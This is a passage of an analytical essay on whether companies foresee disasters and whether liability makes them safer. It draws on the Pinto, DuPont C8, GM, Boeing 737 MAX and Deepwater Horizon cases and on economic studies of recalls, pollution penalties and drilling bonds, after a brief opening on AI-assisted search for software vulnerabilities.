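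Microsoft now has an AI system that examines the code, settings and network connections of its cloud services together, looking for weaknesses that a review of any one part would miss. Microsoft's engineers have confirmed more than 90% of the system's findings, so few are false alarms, but this figure doesn't measure what share of the flaws the system finds.

Developers can miss a flaw for years without being negligent. OpenBSD's developers prioritized security and still missed one for 27 years. Suppose a flaw's expected harm is $200,000, and finding it would have cost $1 million in 2010 but costs $10,000 with an AI model today. It made sense for a vendor not to search for the flaw in 2010, but now the search is worth its cost. The Android figures are better evidence of neglect elsewhere in the industry, because memory-safe languages were available for years before many vendors used them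 for new code.

FFmpeg is different because no single company is responsible for it. Volunteers do much of the maintenance, and although many companies build the program into their products, each can leave the others to pay for a security review. The European rules largely exempt free software developed outside a business, so the companies that sell products containing such software must check it.

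Cheaper searching could also overturn one of Anderson's most pessimistic arguments. He imagined a product with a million flaws, each of which would take an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours will find about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, but has only a 1% chance of having found the attacker's. (Anderson gives 100,000 and 10%, but his assumptions imply the lower figures.)

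If AI lets both sides do a thousand times as much testing, the attacker will find about 1,000 flaws, but the defender will find all but about 45 of the million. The chance that the attacker knows even one flaw that the defender has missed then falls to less than 5%. However, real flaws are not all equally hard to find, and the defender gets this advantage only if it searches first, repairs what it finds and persuades customers to install the patches.

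## When companies caused disasters, had they seen the danger?

The inquiry into Microsoft's stolen key did not determine whether managers had misjudged the danger or had expected customers to bear most of the harm. There is more evidence for some older disasters, because lawsuits and official inquiries revealed what people inside the companies wrote at the time.

The most famous of these documents is a Ford memo about burning cars. In the 1970s, the fuel tank of the Pinto, a small Ford, could rupture and catch fire in a rear-end collision. In the popular account, Ford calculated that paying for deaths would be cheaper than spending $11 a car to prevent them. The memo does contain a calculation of that kind. It compares the $137.5 million cost of changing 12.5 million vehicles with a total of $49.5 million for 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 each and 2,100 burned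 vehicles at $700 each.

Gary Schwartz, a law professor, corrected this account in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford's staff wrote the memo in 1973, about three years after the Pinto went on sale, to argue against a proposed federal rule on fuel leaks in rollovers. The figures covered American cars and light trucks in general and did not cover rear-end collisions. The $200,000 came from the federal safety regulator's estimate of what a death costs society. So Ford compared the rule's cost with the harm to society as a whole, not with what it expected to pay victims. The result depended on the low value of a life, since the rule would have been worth its cost at about $690,000 per death.

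Schwartz didn't clear Ford of blame. Ford's engineers knew from crash tests that the tank was vulnerable, and the company turned down improvements that would have cost a few dollars a car. Those tests are better evidence against Ford than the memo is.

### What DuPont knew in 1984

DuPont left a much fuller record. From 1951 to 2013 it used the chemical PFOA, or C8, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of C8 into the air, the ground and the Ohio River. About 70,000 people drank contaminated water. An independent panel of scientists later linked C8 to six illnesses, including kidney and testicular cancer. By 2012 doctors had diagnosed at least one of these illnesses in 3,500 of the people who drank the water.

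On 22 May 1984, DuPont managers met at the company's headquarters to decide what to do about C8. They had just learned that it was in the water supplies of two nearby communities. *C-8 Meeting Summary* (Schmid, 1984) describes their discussion.

Those at DuPont's 1984 meeting knew that C8 builds up in the body. Their charts put its half-life in human blood at two years, so a quarter of a dose would remain after four. In 1981 the supplier, 3M, had warned that C8 caused birth defects in rats, and DuPont had moved its female workers away from the chemical. Two of the seven babies DuPont then monitored had eye or nostril defects. But McKusick (1982), in *Meeting with 3M on C-8 (FC-143)*, reported that 3M had since completed one study in rats and one in rabbits, and neither found this effect. By 1984 DuPont's charts listed C8 as moderately toxic but not as a cause of cancer or birth defects, and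 those at the meeting agreed that long-term exposure to low levels was not a health hazard.

Shapira and Zingales find this reassurance unconvincing. DuPont had a strict exposure limit for its workers but none for the public, and nobody at the meeting seems to have checked whether the neighbours' exposure was safe. The managers therefore had serious grounds to worry about the health effects, but also an official view that the harm was small.

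They were more certain that the company might have to pay. Schmid wrote that corporate image and liability would decide the matter, and that DuPont was already liable for 32 years of past use. A month later, DuPont's *C-8 in Off-Plant Water Systems* (1984) listed lawsuits and bad publicity as possible consequences.

It is less clear how large a bill they expected. Shapira and Zingales rely on a warning that C8 was the company's "number one legal issue", but they date it to the 1980s in one place and the early 1990s in another. Their 2017 version quotes a similar warning from 1992. The clearest evidence that insiders feared a huge penalty may therefore come from years after the meeting.

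By then DuPont also knew more about the danger, having learned in 1988 that C8 caused cancer in animals and might do so in people. In 1991 its scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". A company that chooses not to find out how dangerous its product is will estimate the risk poorly, and in DuPont's case bad incentives led to that choice.

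### The price of an incinerator

DuPont's engineers had worked out that an incinerator to destroy C8 would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. They also considered capturing the chemical, which would have cost $2.5 million a year but might have paid for itself if DuPont could reuse it. According to Schmid, none of the options appealed to the managers of the business involved, although the costs were small for the corporation as a whole.

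The meeting ended without a recorded decision. Schmid expected DuPont to eliminate its emissions eventually without penalising the business, and the June charts still listed incineration as a project to pursue. DuPont later decided against incineration. Total releases rose from 37,000 pounds a year in 1984 to 86,806 in 1999, according to the campaign group EWG (2003). At a trial in 2017, the company argued that burning C8 might have released a different toxic chemical. But its own papers listed cost as a reason for the decision and included plans to prevent such a release.

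Shapira and Zingales ask whether the decision was good for DuPont's shareholders. They first put the incinerator's total cost at $18.8 million in 1984 money, discounting the running costs at 5.6% a year after inflation. They estimate the harm to people's health at $369 million or more, counting only the six illnesses among the 70,000 people nearest the plant and valuing a life at $3.6 million. The incinerator was therefore worth its cost to society even if it prevented only 5% of the harm.

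DuPont's own bill came much later. Discounting each payment at 9.8% a year, the interest rate that Shapira and Zingales use, gives these values.

| Year | What DuPont paid for | Amount | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Settlement over contaminated drinking water | $107m | $15m |
| 2005 | Health study and medical monitoring (estimated value) | $350m | $49m |
| 2005 | Federal penalty for withholding information | $16.5m | $2m |
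| 2017 | Settlement of about 3,500 personal claims | $671m | $31m |

The payments total more than $1.1 billion, but they were worth only about $97 million in 1984, which Shapira and Zingales round to $100 million.

If π is the chance of being caught, and the incinerator would have saved DuPont the whole $100 million, it was worth buying only if

π × $100 million > $18.8 million,

which means a chance above about 19%. Below that, a manager who foresaw every later payment and cared only about shareholders would have gone on polluting.

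### Was the chance below 19%?

Nobody knows how likely DuPont's managers thought punishment was. Shapira and Zingales argue that they must have thought the chance was low, because the company's eventual punishment depended on four unlikely events. The farmers who first sued found Robert Bilott, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies, through a family connection. DuPont's staff wrote frank emails without realising that a court could obtain them. West Virginia had just begun to let people sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they became ill. Bilott's team used settlement money to pay residents $400 each for a blood test and an interview, which produced a study of about 65,000 people. If each event had a 50% chance, the chance of all four was about 6%.

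This is weak evidence, because any particular route to discovery looks improbable afterwards and there may have been other routes. In 2000, for example, 3M announced that it would stop making C8, after one of its employees took concerns to the regulator. A less determined lawyer might also have won a settlement, though a smaller one. Better evidence comes from 1991, when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered reduced penalties to companies that admitted to risks they should already have reported. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. Chemical companies had evidently been withholding a lot of information about risks without being caught.

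The 19% figure also depends on several assumptions, and some of them can be changed without leaving the evidence.

| Assumption | Chance of being caught at which the incinerator pays |
|---|---|
| Shapira and Zingales's calculation | 19% |
| The incinerator runs only until 2013, when DuPont stopped using C8 | 15% |
| DuPont pays another $1bn forty years after the decision | 15% |
| Getting caught also costs $100m in lost business, in 1984 value | 9% |
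| Interest is 13.5%, the ten-year government bond rate in May 1984 | 27% |
| The incinerator prevents only half of the liability | 38% |

The $18.8 million appears to include running the incinerator forever, which explains the second row. The last row is probably the most important. The proposed incinerator would have treated only the exhaust from the plant's dryers. DuPont was sending as much C8 into the river as into the air, and planned to reduce the river pollution separately by using a substitute in one of its processes. An incinerator also could not have removed the liability for the previous 32 years. Shapira and Zingales point out that installing one might have drawn attention to the old pollution. If so, DuPont had even less financial reason to act than they calculated.

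Their estimate of the harm to society is less cautious than they suggest. In the 2017 version, deaths from kidney cancer account for more than three-quarters of the harm, and the calculation applies the risk faced by the most heavily exposed people to all 70,000 people. But even without any kidney cancer, the harm would be about $75 million, and the incinerator would have been worth its cost if it had prevented a quarter of that.

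Shapira and Zingales conclude that bad management does not explain the decision, since it may have been the right one for shareholders. Schmid's memo makes this less certain. He expected the legal and medical departments to favour eliminating C8 and the product group to say that its business could not afford to. A manager whose division would have to pay for the incinerator, while the whole corporation would bear the cost of any later lawsuit, had a reason to refuse however likely DuPont was to be caught. None of the documents shows DuPont's directors or chief executives taking an active part in the decision.

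### Courts, regulators and reputation

Secrecy caused most of the delay in the courts. People can't sue over a chemical they have never heard of, and about 85,000 chemicals are on the market. The first lawsuit began only because a family's cattle died after drinking from a creek beside a DuPont landfill. At DuPont, a lawyer held workshops on what employees should not write down about C8. Companies can also pay victims extra to keep a settlement confidential, so the next victim has to build a case from nothing. In the formula for what a company expects to pay, secrecy lowered both DuPont's chance of being held responsible and the present value of the bill. Higher damages would have helped less than it seems, because they would also have given the company more reason to hide the evidence.

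Regulators depended on the same hidden information. A 1976 law presumed that chemicals already in use were safe, and the EPA could not demand tests of them without evidence of a substantial risk, which usually only the manufacturer had. DuPont had set its own limit of one part per billion for C8 in the community's drinking water. When it found more than that, it raised the limit to 150 parts per billion. Close ties between companies and officials further weakened enforcement. The state regulator who signed an agreement with DuPont later joined the consulting firm that DuPont hired to carry it out.

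Loss of reputation came too late to worry the people who had made the decision. By 2003, when the national press first took a serious interest, 19 of DuPont's 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales searched the coverage and found no sign that it had hurt any of the directors' reputations. People who bought Teflon pans had not drunk the water, so most had no personal reason to stop buying. According to a shareholder group's report, *DuPont Shareholders Know More*, DuPont generally did not tell investors what it had learned, so they could not react to the danger either.

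In 2015 DuPont also moved its Teflon business into a separate company, Chemours. The Intercept's *DuPont May Dodge Toxic Lawsuits by Pulling a Disappearing Act* (2016) reported that Chemours received 62% of DuPont's environmental liabilities, while the businesses it took over had produced 19% of DuPont's sales. The judge in the C8 cases warned that the move would not necessarily protect DuPont, which settled two years later. The move still shows how a wealthy company can shift its dangerous business into a company with less money to pay victims.

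### A one-dollar repair at General Motors

At General Motors, different people knew about different parts of the danger. The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars could slip out of position while the car was moving, stalling the engine and disabling the airbags.

In 2005 GM rejected a stronger ignition switch because it saw no acceptable business case for one. The switch would have cost less than a dollar more per car, plus $400,000 to retool the production line, according to The Truth About Cars' *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (2014). That comes to about $1.2 million for the 800,000 cars in GM's first recall, in 2014. GM eventually forfeited $900 million to the US government, compensated the families of 124 people who had died, and paid for the recalls.

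If GM had considered only the $900 million penalty, discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the stronger switch would have been worth buying to remove a 0.3% chance of that penalty. Unlike DuPont, GM had reason to want the repair even if it cared only about its shareholders.

GM's board hired Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the company took so long to act. His *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) traced the fault through years of meetings and committees. Staff had treated stalling as a customer satisfaction issue because they thought drivers could still steer, as MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) explains. The engineers working on the problem did not realise that a stall disabled the airbags. GM's lawyers had been warned that the company might have to pay punitive damages, according to Insurance Journal (2014),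 yet senior officials knew few details. Valukas found no deliberate cover-up, and he couldn't establish who on the committees had made the decisions.

One of GM's accounting rules made a repair harder to approve. A team that changed a part had to pay for the change in every vehicle that used it, as Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle* reports from the inquiry. The team would therefore have paid for a new switch that would have spared the whole company the lawsuits. DuPont's product group was in much the same position.

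The Center for Auto Safety disputes that GM's leaders were unaware. Its *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas re* (2014) accuses Valukas, whose law firm already worked for GM, of leaving out evidence that top management had long regarded stalling as a safety defect. The group also says he ignored 2,004 death and injury claims that GM had reported to the regulator. If the group is right, more people had the warning than his report suggests. Even so, the repair cost so little that it is hard to see the delay as a profitable gamble.

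### Boeing's assumptions about pilots

Boeing's engineers relied on pilots to save the 737 MAX if its new MCAS software went wrong. MCAS could push the plane's nose down automatically based on a single sensor. The 737 MAX went into service in 2017. In October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed, killing all 189 people on board, and less than five months later an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed, killing 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). In both cases a faulty sensor reading had set off MCAS.

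Boeing was trying to catch up with Airbus's A320neo. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes heavy pressure to cut costs, keep to the schedule and avoid slowing the production line. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the expense of retraining pilots in simulators, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required such training.

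Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a fault in MCAS and correct it within seconds. But in 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to do so in a simulator and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing dismissed employees' concerns about MCAS or did too little about them, according to AirInsight (2020). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, was a weak check. Its managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020).

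Boeing had information that should have changed its assumption, so this was partly a failure of foresight. Boeing also stood to gain a lot from the assumption, because giving every customer Southwest's discount would have cost it about $5 billion on 5,000 orders. By January 2020 the company expected the grounding of the MAX to cost it more than $18 billion. A purely selfish company would have accepted simulator training to avoid that loss only if the training reduced the chance of a grounding by more than about 27 percentage points. Another available safeguard was to make MCAS compare the two sensors the aircraft already carried, as Boeing did after the crashes.

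Ignorance is a much weaker explanation for what happened after the first crash. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a repair, the fleet could have about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The planes kept flying while Boeing worked on new software. Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the House report after both crashes, and hindsight may have made the early warnings look clearer than they were. But the FAA made its estimate before the second crash.

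### A familiar danger in the Gulf of Mexico

Oil companies have known since they began drilling that wells can blow out, releasing a burst of oil and gas. In April 2010 a BP well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a rig in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed 11 workers, and more than 200 million gallons of oil escaped.

Shortly before the oil spill, BP sent away technicians who were waiting on the rig to test the cement that sealed the well. The rig reportedly cost as much as $1 million a day, so skipping a test saved a lot of money. ABC13's *Commission releases key findings of BP oil spill investigation* quotes a presidential commission's finding that, "whether purposeful or not", many decisions by BP and its two main contractors had increased the risk and saved time. The commission did not claim that anyone had knowingly traded safety for profit.

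The commission mainly blamed management. According to *Commission won't be last word on Gulf oil spill* (2011), nobody considered the risk they were adding when they made these decisions. Halliburton, which supplied the cement, also did not tell BP that the cement had failed badly in an early test. BP had no tested way to stop a deepwater blowout except drilling a relief well, which takes months, according to Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010).

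BP later put its total cost at about $65 billion. If its managers had expected to pay that much, they would have spent an extra day, at a cost of $1 million, on any check that reduced the chance of a blowout by more than 1 in 65,000. They may have expected to pay far less. A 1990 law capped an offshore operator's liability for economic losses at $75 million, on top of clean-up costs, unless the operator was grossly negligent or had broken federal safety rules. The law therefore gave victims weak protection, but the danger to its workers, rig and well already gave BP enough reason to be careful.

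### Which failed, foresight or incentives?

| Case | What the company hoped to save | What it later paid | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont | $1m to build an incinerator and $1m a year to run it | About $1.1bn by 2017, worth about $100m in 1984 | Contaminated water for 70,000 people, many of whom became ill |
| General Motors | Less than $1 a car, plus $400,000 | $900m, plus compensation and recalls | 124 deaths |
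| Boeing | Development time and pilot training | More than $18bn | 346 deaths |
| Deepwater Horizon | Rig time at up to $1m a day | About $65bn | 11 deaths, and tens of billions of dollars in economic losses |

The GM and Deepwater Horizon disasters were mainly failures of foresight, in that the decision-makers did not put together what others already knew. Both companies could have avoided enormous losses at little expense. Larger penalties might have given senior managers a reason to look for such warnings, but the penalties were already far larger than what the companies saved.

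DuPont's failure was mainly one of incentives. Its managers may have underestimated the harm in 1984, but better information alone would not have made the incinerator profitable. Getting it installed would have required an earlier bill, a greater chance of being caught, or a regulator with the power to order it. Boeing is a mixed case, because its engineers made a false assumption and commercial pressure gave the company a reason not to question it.

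Four disasters are too few to show how often each kind of failure happens, and they probably underrepresent companies that pollute knowingly. A company that correctly judges it can pollute without being caught will usually escape notice, while one that wrongly thinks its product is safe will eventually have a visible accident. If the chance of discovery really was below 19%, more than four companies in DuPont's position would have escaped for every one that ended up in court.

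## Does making companies pay for harm make them safer?

DuPont's history alone can't show whether it would have built its incinerator if it had expected to pay sooner or thought discovery more likely. A better test is to follow many companies as the amount they stand to lose rises or falls. Economists have done this for product recalls, air crashes, pollution, oil drilling and injuries at work.

### Which victims can damage a company's reputation?

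In 1985, Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman published a study of how share prices reacted to American drug and car recalls. Shareholders lost far more than the companies spent on repairing or destroying the faulty products, and competitors' shares fell too. For example, if repairs cost $20 million and the company's value drops by $100 million, investors must expect another $80 million in losses from lawsuits, lost sales or a worse reputation. Jarrell and Peltzman thought shareholders' losses probably exceeded even the harm to customers, which would give companies more than enough reason to be careful.

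Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the original paper's car recalls in a paper with the same title, *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*. After correcting the data, they found little evidence that shareholders had lost anything. Their criticism did not extend to the drug recalls. Carmakers announce many recalls, most of them minor, and investors may hear about a defect long before the recall. Event studies work badly in those conditions, as they did for software flaws. Barber and Darrough later did find shareholder losses at American and Japanese carmakers, so the evidence on cars is mixed.

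Air crashes are easier to study because they are sudden and investigators work out who caused them. In *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989), Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found that airlines lost about 2% of their share value after crashes that were their own fault, and nothing detectable after other crashes. Higher insurance premiums explained a little less than half of the loss, and Mitchell and Maloney attributed the rest to reputation. A penalty that falls mainly on airlines at fault gives them a reason to take more care.

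Customers of a polluting factory usually have no obvious reason to avoid it, unlike passengers of a careless airline. Karpoff, Lott and Rankine (1999), in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, tested whether customers punish polluters anyway, using 283 cases between 1980 and 1991 in which American regulators or private parties accused listed companies of breaking environmental laws. In one case, a storage tank ruptured and spread radioactive gas over part of Oklahoma.

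Share prices fell by an average of 1.58% when the press first reported an allegation, and by 1.92% when the first report was of a formal charge or a lawsuit. But on average these losses were no larger than the companies' legal penalties, including damages and cleanup costs, so none of the loss could be attributed to lost reputation. By contrast, Karpoff and Lott had earlier found that lost reputation made up more than 90% of the penalty for companies that defrauded the people they did business with.

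Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, reached the same conclusion about pollution with more data. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, also titled *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, they had 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 but could find the fines for only 148. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and confirmed it. In more recent data, they found that share prices fell by less after a violation and that the loss of reputation was still too small to detect.

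Fraud and pollution differ in other ways besides who suffers. For instance, a fraud shows customers that the company is dishonest, while a chemical spill may be an accident. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2011) avoids much of this problem by comparing offences within one industry. It examines financial companies' share prices when British regulators announced penalties against them. The regulators made only one announcement in each case and included the size of the fine, so investors learned of the offence and the fine at the same time.

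On average, the companies' loss of reputation was almost nine times the fine. Armour and colleagues found this loss only when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors. When it had harmed third parties, share prices, if anything, rose slightly. Investors may have been relieved that the case was over, or may have seen that the company had profited at the expense of people who could not retaliate. In a column for VoxEU, the three researchers concluded that regulators should fine companies much more for harming third parties than for harming customers.

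So companies' reputations suffer much more when they harm customers than when they harm strangers. Shareholders still pay when their company's pollution is discovered, but through the courts and regulators. The studies also omit undiscovered violations, such as DuPont's before the first lawsuit.

Another weakness of the legal penalties was that they were unpredictable. The average fine or damage award in the 1999 study was $9.43 million, but the median was $600,000. Forced clean-up and compliance costs averaged about $60 million, with a median of $8 million. Karpoff and colleagues could explain very little of this variation, even when they considered company size and the kind of violation. A company that sees penalties as random has a reason to prevent violations in general, but little reason to prevent the most harmful ones first.

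### Texas makes its oil drillers buy bonds

Oil and gas wells in Texas provide the best evidence on whether companies behave differently when the law makes them pay for harm to strangers.

Over 15 million people in the United States have an oil or gas well within a mile of their home, according to UCSD Economics' *Assistant Professor Judd Boomhower on Environmental Damage Regulation*. An old, unplugged well can contaminate groundwater. Plugging it costs money and brings in no revenue, so an operator with few assets may go out of business and leave an "orphan" well for the state to deal with, which is a small-scale example of the judgment-proof problem.

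In June 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every well operator to post a bond, usually by paying an insurer to guarantee a fixed sum for clean-up. The sum ranged from $25,000 for a few wells to $250,000 for more than a hundred. A weaker rule from 1991 had let many operators avoid buying a bond. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers charged more to operators with little money or a poor safety record, so the operators most likely to abandon their wells faced the largest new cost.

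Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the staggered introduction of the rule in Texas. Each operator had to buy a bond when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months and operators could not change them, so in September 2002, for example, some operators had to have a bond while similar ones did not yet. Boomhower confirmed that operators with different renewal months had about the same output and number of leases (rights to drill on particular pieces of land).

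Many small operators left the industry. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* gives these exit rates for companies that were producing before 1997. Each year runs from March to the following February.

| Operators by size | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
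| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

These were tiny businesses. A typical operator in the smallest fifth took in less than $27,000 a year, compared with more than $1 million in the largest fifth. A general slump in the oil business is unlikely to explain the exits, because the exit rate of large operators hardly changed and exit rates did not jump in neighbouring Louisiana, which had no new rule.

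Most of the oil stayed in production under new owners. In the year Texas introduced the rule, 15.6% of the leases belonging to the smallest 60% of operators changed hands, compared with 9.0% in the surrounding years. The increase was larger for their best leases, from 3.9% to 12.8%. Output at the smaller operators fell by about 5%. Boomhower argues that some of the lost production was so expensive that its cost to society may have exceeded its benefit.

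The rule greatly reduced the number of abandoned wells. Companies leaving the industry orphaned about 0.025 wells for every lease they had operated, down from about 0.08 before the rule. Orphan wells fell from around 16 a month to around three. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23%, with a noticeable drop among small drillers and no meaningful change among large ones.

Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by about 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs. When Boomhower compared Texas with Louisiana, he estimated a fall of 51%, but his figures imply a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 5% to 97%. Half of the blowout records lacked the number that would identify the operator, so he used statewide totals, which do not show whether small drillers had fewer blowouts.

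The evidence on orphan wells is much stronger. The number of orphan wells fell sharply just as the first companies with bonds began to leave, and it fell most among small companies. Texas changed eight other oil and gas rules in 2001 and 2002, but most of the changes were procedural, such as letting operators file permits electronically. Oil prices also rose during these years, which made old wells more worth keeping, but prices rose in Louisiana too, and comparing Texas with Louisiana gave almost the same result.

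Boomhower estimates that an orphan well causes about $120,000 in damage. At that rate, thirteen fewer orphan wells a month would be worth about $19 million a year. Most of the damage estimate comes from a survey of what Texas households would pay to prevent groundwater contamination, so it could easily be far too high or too low, and Boomhower warns against reading it too precisely.

The rule improved safety partly because operators with the worst environmental records tended to leave and companies with better records took over their wells. Boomhower's results therefore don't mean that the same operator became two-thirds less likely to abandon a well. The difference may not matter to people living near the wells, but a regulator can't get the same improvement in an industry where no safer company is ready to take over.

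### A court ruling that let parent companies off

In 1998, by contrast, the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies liable for their subsidiaries' pollution. Under a 1980 law known as Superfund, the federal government can make companies clean up toxic sites they created, at an average cost of $43 million a site. When a subsidiary could not afford the cleanup, some appeals courts had made its parent company pay if the parent controlled the subsidiary or had the power to control it. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court ruled that a parent has to pay as an operator only if it directly ran the polluting facility.

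The ruling changed little in parts of the country where courts already took the narrower view. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) compared plants in those areas with plants in areas where parents had just gained protection, using a sample of 6,953 parent companies. They made the comparison both among plants with the same parent and among plants using the same chemicals, so that changes affecting a whole company or all users of a chemical would not distort the result.

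Over the next five years, the newly protected companies' plants released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. They also made 15–17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution, such as modifying equipment. Their output and employment did not change detectably, so higher production does not explain the extra waste.

The increase came mainly from financially weak subsidiaries. The theory predicts this, because a parent's protection matters only when its subsidiary can't pay. Investors also seem to have recognized that the ruling mattered, since shares in the parents most exposed to it gained about 1% around the time the Supreme Court heard the arguments.

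American plants report their own emissions, so some of the increase could reflect more honest reporting by companies with less to fear. But pollution prevention also fell, which makes it less likely that honest reporting explains all of the increase. Akey and Appel also measure pollution in pounds of waste, which only roughly indicates how much harm it did.

Raising the penalty for pollution would not solve this problem, because it would give parent companies more reason to move dangerous work into separate companies, as DuPont did with Chemours. Texas dealt with a similar problem by making small operators post bonds too.

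### Workers' compensation

Workers can demand higher pay for a dangerous job, but only if they know it is dangerous. American states also require most employers to insure their workers against injury, and the insurance pays whether or not the employer was careless. A large employer's premium depends heavily on its own claims record. A small employer pays a rate closer to the average for its industry, so preventing an accident saves it less.

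Michael Moore and W. Kip Viscusi estimated how much workers' compensation affects deaths at work. In research published in 1989 and 1990, they compared states, some of which pay injured workers and bereaved families much more than others. Death rates were lower where benefits were higher. They calculated that without workers' compensation, the rate of job deaths would have been between a fifth and a third higher.

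They studied deaths because a death is much harder to hide or exaggerate than an injury. When benefits rise, workers have more reason to report a strained back and to stay at home until it heals, so claims for minor injuries may increase even while workplaces become safer.

Their evidence is weaker than Boomhower's because states choose their own benefits. A state with strong unions might have both generous benefits and safer workplaces, and it would then look as if the benefits had made workplaces safer when the unions had. An effect of this size is still plausible, because deaths at work are common enough for insurers to estimate the danger of each industry, and an accident raises a large employer's premiums within a few years.

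### Companies that are short of money

A company that expects to pay for an accident may still put off safety spending if it needs the cash sooner. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, looked for signs of this in the records of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accident rate with its previous year's operating margin, which is profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue. Because the margin came from the year before, the cost of the accidents could not explain a low margin.

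An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with about 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. Most of these accidents killed nobody. The estimate is imprecise, and if margins and accidents were unrelated, chance would still produce one at least as large about 7% of the time.

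The link between higher profits and fewer accidents became clearer when Rose compared each airline with itself in more and less profitable years. The link is therefore unlikely to exist only because some airlines had good managers who both made money and kept planes safe. It was strongest for small airlines, where a profit margin ten percentage points higher went with about 20% fewer accidents. Rose found no clear link for the largest airlines, although the differences between the size groups could have been due to chance.

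The contrast between small and large airlines was sharper for less serious incidents, such as planes flying too close to each other. Between 1981 and 1986, each extra percentage point of profit went with 4–8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines, while at large airlines higher profits went with more reports. Reported incidents are an unreliable measure because an airline in financial trouble may not report them all. But if struggling small airlines underreported, the true link between their low profits and danger would be even stronger than the one Rose found.

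Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that regulators may give them less freedom to skimp on safety. Her data could not distinguish between these explanations. If the second is right, close inspection can protect safety spending when profits fall.

In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw found a similar pattern in factories, shops and other workplaces. Injury rates were higher at companies with more debt, and they rose after cash flow fell and dropped after it increased, including when the change had little to do with how well the company was run. Companies with more injuries were also worth substantially less, so shareholders would probably have gained from better safety. But a company that can borrow only at a high rate may have to pass up safety investments. For example, a $1 million machine guard that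 saves $150,000 a year is worth buying with money borrowed at 8%, but not at 20%.

Some managers cut safety even when the company has enough money. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), Judson Caskey and N. Bugra Ozel found that companies that only just met stock-market analysts' profit forecasts had injury rates about 10% higher than companies that missed the forecasts or beat them comfortably. Employees at the companies that only just met forecasts also had heavier workloads, and these companies made unusual cuts to spending that managers can easily postpone.

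Companies that comfortably beat analysts' forecasts did not have high injury rates. They would have if the pattern arose only because busy years raise both profits and injuries. The pattern was weaker where unions were stronger and where an employer's insurance premium depended more on its own injury claims. The insurance result suggests that making employers pay for injuries protects safety spending from the pressure to meet a forecast.

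Studies of financial distress have mixed results. According to economic theory, a company close to bankruptcy should take bigger risks, because its owners keep the gains while its creditors bear most of the losses. Gilje (2016) found that oil and gas companies approaching distress made less risky investments instead. Bellon and Boualam (2024), in *Pollution-Shifting vs. Downscaling*, found that oil and gas companies polluted more for their size as they became more distressed.

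Both findings make sense if the companies were mainly trying to save cash. Exploring for a new oil field and neglecting pollution control are both risky, but exploring requires spending money now, while neglecting pollution control saves it. If this explanation is right, a shortage of money is most dangerous when the spending that costs a company least to cut is spending that protects other people.

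### From familiar harms to new ones

Companies took more care when they had to pay for more of the harm, and less when they could pay for less. The size of the response varied widely. Orphan wells in Texas fell by about two-thirds, while the Bestfoods ruling changed emissions by less than a tenth. Polinsky and Shavell reported that John Graham found no detectable effect of product liability on car deaths.

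These results probably differ because some companies already had more reason to prevent harm than others. A Texas driller with $27,000 in revenue had almost nothing to lose by abandoning a well, and refineries don't avoid oil from careless drillers, so the bond was the first real penalty such companies faced. Most of the subsidiaries in the Bestfoods study could pay for their own pollution and were still liable for it. Carmakers already faced safety regulators and worried customers, so lawsuits added less pressure. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it by making the same legal change in several industries.

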